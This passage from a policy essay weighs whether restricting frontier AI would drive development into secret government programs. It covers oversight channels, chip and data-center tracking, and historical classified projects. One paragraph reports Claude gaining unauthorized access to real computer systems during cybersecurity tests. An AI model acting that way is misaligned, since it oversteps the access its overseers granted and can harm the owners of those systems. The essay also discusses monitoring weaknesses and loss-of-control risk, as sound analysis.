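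State law has begun to require some of this openness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also forbids retaliation against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours.

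The public will learn less from these laws than it might expect. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized summary each year. It also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

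Outside evaluators see more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the danger from AI agents working inside their companies. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and explained how they differed. METR wrote the second version in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text.

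Outside attention can also lead a company to find problems it has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The search had overlooked some transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material METR had requested, and they contained a fourth case, from January, that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

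The remaining channels don't depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government put the Pentagon's reasons before judges, and reporters revealed the National Security Agency's request to pause cryptography research. Millions of users also try things that no tester thought of.

### What companies already withhold

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the fall of 2026 show how far this openness goes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out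 misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much better access. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the assessment begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

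The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both statements can be true, but the second is more worrying. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

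So outsiders got a rather alarming conclusion and couldn't check most of the evidence. But they learned that the evidence existed, who had removed it and why, because METR had negotiated the right to tell them. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Someone who reviews a classified program normally has no such right, and may not be allowed to admit the review took place.

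The companies also have models the public has never used. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That would be a big improvement, but Anthropic could withdraw the access.

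### Which channels would end

| Channel | Private developer now | Classified program |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Anyone can read them, with redactions | Only cleared officials can read them |
| Outside evaluators | Nonprofits publish on terms the company sets | Cleared evaluators report to the agency |
| Incident reports | State officials receive some, and companies publish others | The agency's leaders receive them, and perhaps its inspector general and Congress |
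| Whistleblowers | They can go to state or federal officials | They can go to an inspector general or a congressional committee |
| Courts | Filings and rulings are mostly public | The government can withhold evidence as a state secret |
| Press | Sources risk their jobs and a lawsuit | Sources risk prison |
| Users | Millions of people test the product | Cleared staff test it |

The right-hand column describes a program that has moved entirely out of commercial development. A company that did classified work under contract while still selling chatbots would keep publishing system cards for the chatbots, and outsiders could infer some things about the classified work from them. The classified testing that began under the June 2026 order already runs alongside public releases.

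State law wouldn't cover the classified work. A state can't regulate a federal agency without the federal government's consent, and California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Pentagon could therefore write a secrecy clause that exempted the work under a contract from SB 53's reporting requirements.

Courts would also become much less useful to outsiders, as a case about a 1948 plane crash suggests. An American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Three of the victims' widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it would reveal military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance of the plane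 and contained almost nothing about the equipment. If a laboratory lost control of an AI system, the agency in charge could make the same argument, and a judge would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting a secret or hiding its own failure.

### Oversight by people with clearances

Classified work has its own overseers, who can in principle learn far more than METR does. The strictest rules apply to special access programs, classified programs with extra limits on who may know about them. The Pentagon can't start one until it has notified the congressional defense committees and waited 30 days. It must also send them an annual report with each program's cost and purpose. But the defense secretary can waive the full report for an especially sensitive program and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. A superintelligence program would be an obvious candidate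 for a waiver.

Members who do know about a program have sometimes fought it effectively. In December 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller told the Senate that he objected to a secret program as wasteful and dangerous, but he didn't say what it was. Journalists soon identified it as a stealthy spy satellite. The Senate intelligence committee had tried to cancel it two years running, but other committees had kept funding it. According to press reports, the director of national intelligence canceled it in 2007.

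Oversight of the CIA's secret detention and interrogation program went much worse. The program began in 2002, and at first the agency told only the leaders of the intelligence committees. The full Senate committee got a briefing in September 2006, hours before President Bush described the program on television. The agency's inspector general had written a highly critical review in 2004, but it stayed secret. The committee started its inquiry only after newspapers reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. It examined more than six million pages of records and published a damning summary in 2014. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly accessed computers that the committee's staff were using.

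Even a well-informed member of Congress may be unable to tell the public what they know. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't correct it without revealing a classified program. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave reporters documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended the practice. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but hardly anyone has used that protection to reveal secrets since 1971, when Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

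Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, also have a mixed record. After a leak in 1991 exposed Timber Wind, a secret program to build a nuclear-powered rocket, the Pentagon's inspector general investigated and found that officials hadn't adequately justified its special access status. But the defense secretary can halt the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump fired about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

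Intelligence employees can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has a week to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's telephone call with Ukraine's president, though the inspector general had found it credible. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and the White House released it within weeks. Trump fired the inspector general the following year. The channel worked in this case, but a more timid official could have kept the complaint from Congress by staying silent.

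In most of these cases, the overseers acted forcefully only after something had leaked. That may be partly because successful quiet oversight is rarely recorded. A committee that privately talks an agency out of a bad idea leaves little trace. Still, the pattern suggests that cleared oversight works best with support from the press and public, and is a poor replacement for them.

AI would also be harder to oversee than a satellite. METR's specialists had extensive internal data and still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Members of Congress would have to judge similar evidence with far fewer specialists to help them, and couldn't ask outside experts who lacked clearances.

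Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes ways to strengthen oversight inside a government program. Technical teams would report to the program's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Auditors would review the project's risk management. Engineers could raise formal dissents anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve each one. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting people who have a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing law requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show before the technology's worst accident has happened.

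These measures would help leaders learn of trouble early, but they would not inform the public, which would have to trust that the leaders listened. The US government is also not obliged to adopt any of them.

### Secret contents and secret existence

The government can admit that a program exists but hide what it does, or it can hide the program's existence too, which the Pentagon calls an unacknowledged program. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, was founded in 1961, but the government didn't officially acknowledge it until 1992, although newspapers had named it in the 1970s. Even in 1994, senators complained that they hadn't understood how much the office was spending on a new headquarters near Dulles Airport, a project costing more than $300 million.

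The details of a secret program are usually easier to protect than its existence. The F-117 stealth fighter first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. In 1986 a toy company was already selling a model kit of the secret fighter because so many people had guessed that one existed, but the model looked nothing like the real plane.

If the government admitted to a superintelligence program but hid its results, voters could still oppose it, researchers could refuse to join, other countries could demand talks, and campaigners could shame its leaders. None of this could happen if nobody knew the program existed. By Poznansky's reasoning, a government that secretly broke a complete ban would hide its program's existence, so the public would be less able to oppose the program than it would under a national-security exemption.

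### What gives a large project away

The existence of a frontier AI project is hard to hide because the computers are enormous. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which will cost about $32 billion and use as much electricity as Seattle. In July 2025, around 3,000 people from many organizations were working there. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

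Epoch AI, a research group, says it tracks data centers by combining satellite images with building permits and company statements. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, it says it can estimate a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, since nobody can rely on permits and company publications alone. Epoch AI concludes that the comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat misleading, because a project this large would be much harder to keep secret today.

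Levin and Maas suggested the opposite, that a government could hide an AI project more easily by spreading it over many sites. Both views have some merit. A satellite can show that a building full of chips exists, but not what the chips are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* reports that Epoch AI admits even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it, because some rental deals are secret. Epoch is also more likely to miss sites that draw less than 100 megawatts. The largest data center on its list in mid-2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is publicly known to be in Tennessee. If an agency rented part of a site like that, satellite images would look the same.

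Outsiders could also look for signs of a large project in government spending. The American government publishes the total of its main intelligence budget, which was $76.5 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Building a site like Abilene would cost more than 40% of that, which would be difficult to overlook even if the cost were spread over two or three years, though rent for a few floors of someone else's data center could easily go unnoticed.

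Researchers' behavior may be a better clue than buildings. In the 1940s, a sudden silence in the journals gave the Soviets a clue. That signal would be weaker now, because frontier developers already leave much of their best work unpublished. But well-known AI researchers talk often, at conferences and online, and their friends would notice if thirty of them took vague jobs in the same town. Outsiders would have less to notice if the researchers kept their old jobs while their employer took on a classified contract.

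An insider might also reveal the program. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about whether a company could hide very rapid AI progress, notes that a leak becomes more likely as the breakthrough gets bigger and more people know about it. Suppose 300 researchers know about a program and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 26% in the first year and 78% over five years. If each researcher's chance is one in ten thousand, the five-year figure falls to about 14%. These inputs are invented, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, though a good or bad leader might influence everyone at once. One reason the essay gives for governments not to bother with secrecy is that foreign intelligence services would likely find out anyway. But Carson's work on secret wars suggests that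 a rival that found out might not tell the public.

### Tracking chips

Campaigners for a pause have answered the displacement argument by pointing to the size of these projects. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* accepts that a ban might tempt "a rogue (state) actor" to develop AI in secret. It argues that inspectors could find large projects by tracking sales of GPUs, the specialized chips that train AI, and that the power supply and custom buildings would be hard to hide. It adds that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the chip supply tightly enough to keep chips from uncooperative states, and that a ban would remove the business incentive to continue development.

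Chip tracking is a reasonable answer to the fear of a foreign or criminal project. It is a much weaker answer to the fear of development moving into a classified American program, because the American government would do much of the tracking. An agency that wanted chips could buy them legally or use a contractor's, and the officials who kept the sales records would have no reason to alert the public. PauseAI wants an international treaty, under which foreign inspectors could look for American chips too. Without a treaty, the public would depend on groups like Epoch, which can't demand anyone's records.

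Chip tracking hasn't worked perfectly against foreign buyers either. Epoch AI describes an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. Investigators caught this only after many chips had gone missing, and nobody knows how many smaller diversions they missed.

The most detailed published estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's work. Each side would track new chips from the factory, trace existing ones through customer records and send auditors to the other's data centers. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the group expects the two countries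 to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

According to an estimate quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. The group behind the estimate has 80% confidence in that range. Its middle estimate was about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 equivalents, a tiny share of the world's chips at the time of the deal but roughly the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest single site of mid-2026.

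Those figures describe how many chips could go missing, not the chance that a secret program stays secret. The group's forecasters think someone would very likely discover a hidden project of about 500,000 H100 equivalents in the years that followed, but they are less sure of this and give no percentage. They disagreed among themselves while writing the scenario and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. The estimates also assume a treaty, competent American enforcement and cheating by China, so they don't measure how likely American citizens are to learn about a program run by their own government.

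Plan A can tolerate some cheating because it calculates that a hidden project with few chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. That calculation depends on computing power remaining scarce and important.

Outsiders have reason to doubt that they can judge a project by its size. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. If outsiders overestimated the compute used to train publicly available models,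 they would do no better with a classified program.

A run of 10^26 operations is fairly small by current standards. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could finish it in about a month. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, they would draw about 85 megawatts, which is small enough that Epoch's tracking is patchy. The 1.5 million hidden chips in the Plan A estimate could finish the same run in about two days. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) thought governments could probably see each other's AI projects while training took many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this might change.

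The day after Kaplan's statement, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another commenter replied that Kaplan had written "most", so the strongest models, such as Mythos, may have used more. Researchers also run many experiments before training the final model, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A secret program trying to advance the frontier would need many more chips than one only repeating what a company had already done.

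Kaplan's figure suggests that compute thresholds may miss openly developed models too. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the testing rules in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill start at the same number. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may therefore fall below that threshold, although the company still publishes system cards for them. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss may track a model's abilities better than the size of its data center does, but measuring it requires access to the model, so outsiders would know a classified model's loss only if the program disclosed it.

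## Whether a government program would be slower or easier to restrain

Defenders of a taboo can accept that some work would move into a secret program and still deny that this would make things worse. They may argue that a government program would take much longer than the companies to build superintelligence, or that it would be easier to stop. These claims need separate evidence, because a slow program can still be very hard to cancel.

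### Money, chips and people

Private companies spend far more on AI than the American military does. In early 2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centers for AI. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Its July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Together the contracts were worth at most $800 million, about 0.1 percent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

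The government could spend much more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for the military. But matching the four companies' spending would take about three fifths of that, and Congress would have to cut spending on ships and soldiers' pay or borrow the money.

The government also owns few of the chips needed to train advanced AI. El Capitan, the computer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons work, has about 44,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 for training AI. Together they have about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a machine with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips, which would have perhaps a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

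Still, El Capitan could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over two months if nobody used it for anything else. Going by Kaplan's disclosure, a run of that size would be enough for most of the Claude models released in 2026, though the experiments that come before it also need computing power.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a few large companies hold most of the talent and chips. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. The government can get around its salary limit by hiring through contractors, as it does at the nuclear weapons laboratories, but clearances are harder to avoid. A top-secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025, and normally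 only citizens can get one. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that only 37% of the top AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degrees there, and slightly more had earned theirs in China.

Procurement also tends to be slow when the technology still has to be invented. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major weapons programs were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. But the Pentagon can move quickly when a company has already built what it wants, as when it announced its deal with OpenAI within days of its ultimatum to Anthropic.

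Current officials intend to move quickly. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* recounts a speech in which Hegseth promised to treat obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks". He wanted monthly reports on how fast the department was deploying AI. In a January 2026 memo to commanders, which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo was about adopting AI, not building superintelligence, but it seems unlikely that a program under the same leadership would be slow out of caution. It might be slow anyway, given that the Senate Appropriations Committee was still complaining about the "lagging pace" at which the military bought new technology.

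### Fast and slow state programs

The Apollo program shows how quickly a government can work. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing, and two astronauts walked on the moon in July 1969. Barnett and Scher estimate that the government spent about half a percent of national income on Apollo in its peak years. The same share today would be about $160 billion a year, or a quarter of what the four cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. So an AI program on Apollo's scale could be smaller than the private effort it was meant to overtake.

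Apollo's engineers also knew roughly what they had to build. Work on the rocket's main engines had started in the 1950s, and by mid-1962 NASA had chosen how it would land on the Moon. The engineers still had enormous problems to solve, but they didn't have to discover new physics first.

Kennedy canceled a program to build a nuclear-powered bomber two months before he proposed the moon landing. The government had spent 15 years and about a billion dollars on the bomber without flying one. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission shared the work, officials kept changing its goals, and nobody had a good way to shield the crew from the reactor without making the plane too heavy.

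From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was supposed to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason. The program produced useful technology but nothing close to its original goal, because nobody in the 1980s knew how to reach it. A Japanese government project of the same decade had similar ambitions and also failed.

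A state can be slow even with a known goal and a determined rival if its priorities are muddled. The Soviet government approved its own moon landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and let competing design bureaus fight over the work. The program's giant rocket failed on all four test flights. The government kept the program secret and denied until 1989 that it had existed. Secrecy can't have been the main reason the program failed, since the Manhattan Project succeeded in secret, but it didn't save the Soviets any time.

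These cases suggest that a government is fast when its leaders give a program priority, pay for it, and know fairly clearly what to build. A superintelligence program would have a clearer idea of what to build today than DARPA had in 1983, because companies have found methods that keep producing better models. It's still unknown whether those methods will lead to superintelligence. If they don't, a government program might spend heavily and stall, though the companies presumably would too.

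### Taking over a working company

Most of the reasons to expect a slow program apply only if the government starts from nothing. If it absorbed a frontier developer, it would get the weights, the code, the chips and a staff who know how to use them. It could also pool chips that rival companies now keep apart. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might do this through the Defense Production Act without the government formally owning a company, and that this could amount to a ban on training frontier models anywhere else. Lawyers disagree about whether using the Act this way would work without the approval of Congress or the courts.

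A takeover would still cause delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is two years from superintelligence, that moving it into a classified program takes six months, and that work then proceeds a fifth more slowly. The remaining work takes two and a half years instead of two, so superintelligence arrives a year late. If the company is only six months away when the government takes over, the same disruption delays it by about seven and a half months. If pooled chips instead make the project 50% faster than the company was, a takeover with two years of work left brings superintelligence forward by about two months, even after the six-month move.

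It's not obvious which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. Losing foreign researchers would hurt a government program, and some staff would leave over the military connection, as Liguori left Google DeepMind. A single project would also lose the pressure to keep up with rivals, and if it were badly managed, no better-run competitor could overtake it.

But people will probably matter less as AI does more of the research. A government that acquired a model able to do most of a researcher's job could run copies of it without salaries or clearances, and would need far fewer of the researchers who refused to join. Its main constraint would then be chips, which are easier to seize or rent than researchers are to recruit. The belief that state programs are slow is therefore more reliable for a takeover in the next year or so than for one after AI can do most AI research.

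### Reasons to think a state could stop

A halt requires every developer to stop. If five companies each had an even chance of agreeing to stop, and each decided independently, all five would agree about 3% of the time. If a government project were the only developer, one decision would be enough. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a US national project would be extremely dangerous, but they concede that it might make a later halt simpler because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. They also suggest that such a project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt.

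A government could halt its own program more quickly than it could halt private ones, because the president wouldn't need a new law or have to win lawsuits. This advantage is limited, since the government could also pass a law ordering the companies to stop. But a government that builds superintelligence is no longer an impartial regulator of it. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because the two jobs conflicted.

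A state program also has no investors to satisfy. Belfield argues that companies rush because of competition, shareholders and limited cash, and because most of the harm they might do would fall on others. But governments also have deadlines. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather might cause a seal on the space shuttle *Challenger* to fail. NASA managers, under pressure to keep to a busy schedule, disputed the advice. The contractor's managers then overruled their engineers, and seven astronauts died the next day.

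NASA stopped flying astronauts for about 20 months after a fire killed three of them during an Apollo test in 1967, and it grounded the shuttles for 32 months after the Challenger accident in 1986. So a government can halt even a prestigious program after a disaster. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because the first disaster might leave nobody able to order a halt.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a centralized project to be able to stop before anything goes wrong, though her report takes no position on whether centralization is a good idea. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for its safety before each new stage. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop anyone from training a new model or giving an existing model more authority. A separate team would estimate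 the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint.

Urgent warnings would travel through something like the intelligence agencies' CRITIC system, which the government set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Private companies have few of these restraints in legally enforceable form, so a government project that adopted all of them would probably be easier to stop than OpenAI is. But a president in a hurry would have little reason to accept a board that could overrule him, so Congress would need to create the board before the project became urgent.

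Supporters of this half of the argument also point out that states, unlike companies, sign treaties. Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American germ weapons program led fairly directly to an international ban. Belfield describes a more mechanical way to bind several governments to one another, in which advanced chips could require cryptographic approval from all of them before a large training run began, giving each a veto. Engineers would have to build this into future chips, so it wouldn't restrain a government that already had plenty of chips without it.

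Belfield prefers a project that the United States runs with its allies and leading companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best rank:

| Desired property | Private | National | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People widely accept it as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't encourage racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
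| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Its owner is unlikely to misuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgments, and he says there is no consensus among his colleagues. The allied project ranks best on every property except security and feasibility. He models it mainly on the F-35 fighter program, which he admits is notorious for running late and over budget. The first two columns are the relevant ones for displacement. Belfield thinks a national project would be safer than a private one and harder to steal from, but more likely to start a race, provoke a conflict or abuse its power.

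Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic. They rate the risk of losing control as high for both a US national project and lightly regulated companies, and they think the national project carries more risk of war and permanent authoritarian rule. They rate its risk of misuse as low, which is compatible with Belfield's view because they mean misuse by terrorists and other outsiders, while he means misuse by the people in charge. A classified program could well be better than a company at keeping a dangerous model from criminals but worse at keeping it from a president who wanted to rule indefinitely.

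### Rivals and secrecy

The main reason to doubt that a state could stop is that it would be building superintelligence to beat another state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it very dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about surviving, then a rival that saw itself losing would have strong reasons to fight. The paper also argues that a race would raise the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

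But they don't conclude that racing is inevitable. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each country would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it doubts the other will.

To see how much trust is needed, suppose a country assigns a value of 4 to both sides holding back, 3 to racing alone, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back alone. If *p* is the chance that its rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. With these invented values, holding back is better only if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

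Classified programs make that confidence much harder to get. If the United States closed its companies' projects and opened a secret one, China would lose most of the public evidence it now has about how far American AI has come and what it is for. Even if the president then ordered a halt, Chinese officials might not see any difference. A state program is easier to bind by treaty only if the other side can inspect it, so the argument that government programs are easier to restrain is much stronger for an acknowledged program than for a secret one.

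Rivals could try to stop a government program as well as speed up their own work. Barnett and Scher expect a US national project to alarm other countries, and they list sabotage and a Russian nuclear threat among the ways it could go wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Companies also alarm foreign governments, especially when they work for the National Security Agency, but China can see a chatbot company's plans as partly commercial, while a secret military project would be harder to interpret as harmless.

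### Power, dissent and cancellation

A single project would also concentrate power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, found it very unclear overall whether Western countries should merge their efforts. It tentatively guessed that merging would be bad because too much power would end up in one place. Given this uncertainty, it recommends trying to make either arrangement safer rather than trying to make a merger more likely.

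*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also questions whether a single project would end racing at home. Teams inside it could still compete, and a government could slow a race between several companies by regulating them. The essay adds that competitors sometimes improve one another's behavior because each has a reason to look for faults in the others' systems, whereas a government monopoly would have no competitor to do this.

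Leaders can't stop a program if nobody tells them something is wrong. In 1988 the Navy hired two companies to build the A-12, a stealth attack plane so secret that few officials could check its progress. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress in April 1990 that the program was in good shape. Within a few months the contractors admitted that the plane was late, overweight and far over budget. People who doubted the A-12, like the Manhattan Project's dissenters, had few places outside the program to raise their concerns.

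Once Cheney knew the truth, though, he canceled the A-12 himself, in January 1991. He also tried every year from 1989 to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, but Congress kept funding it because the Marines wanted it and factories in many districts were building parts. It is still flying. The Osprey's supporters could campaign openly, which is harder for supporters of a secret plane, so secrecy may make a program easier for a defense secretary to cancel. Secrecy helps the secretary less when the few legislators who know about a program want to keep it, as when congressional committees kept funding the secret spy satellite.

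A superintelligence program might have both secrecy and political support. The research could be secret while the data centers, power stations and chip factories supporting it provided jobs in many states. Members of Congress could defend the spending without knowing, or saying, what it was for.

### Congress and military AI in 2026

Legislators who want to stop a state program can refuse to fund it, a power they lack over companies. They can also pass laws about what the military may do. In 2026 members of Congress tried to pass such laws for military AI, with modest results so far.

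The attempt began after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Senator Mark Kelly said in March that he and his colleagues were discussing rules for AI in military operations, according to Government Executive's *Senator eyes updating NDAA with AI use guidance* (2026). Democratic senators soon introduced several bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require a very senior official to approve high-risk uses in writing. Congress would have to be notified 15 days before the first deployment or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours after it. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

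In June the committee put its own limits on AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. This was the committee's first attempt to regulate the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft would bar the military from letting AI launch nuclear weapons and from using AI to track people in the United States. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of lethal force.

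The Republican majority accepted these limits although most of the text came from a Democratic bill, which is some reason to hope Congress can restrain the military. But much of the text follows rules the Pentagon already had. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democrats' bills. The draft also relies on a Pentagon testing office to check that weapons work properly, but the Pentagon's budget request that year proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds.

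The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Democrats objected mainly to the cost and to the war with Iran (Bullis (2026), in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*), so the close vote is little evidence about AI. An earlier House draft would only have told the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within a year. In mid-October, the House bill and the Senate committee's bill were still separate (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), and none of the proposed limits had become law.

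The previous year's defense act did become law, and it included the kind of committee on AGI that Senator Rounds had proposed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports no public sign by the end of June that the Pentagon had set up the committee, although the deadline was 1 April. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce it, so the committee may exist. It would have no staff or budget of its own and would need to meet only once every three months.

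The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The requirement excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those the department uses only for research, development or testing. A secret superintelligence project would probably be exempt on both grounds. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the department's most consequential systems.

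Gillibrand's bill has a similar gap. It requires approval before "operational deployment", which it defines to exclude testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. Officials could build a superintelligence in a laboratory without that approval. The Senate committee's draft is also about how the military uses AI, so it wouldn't limit how capable a system the Pentagon could train.

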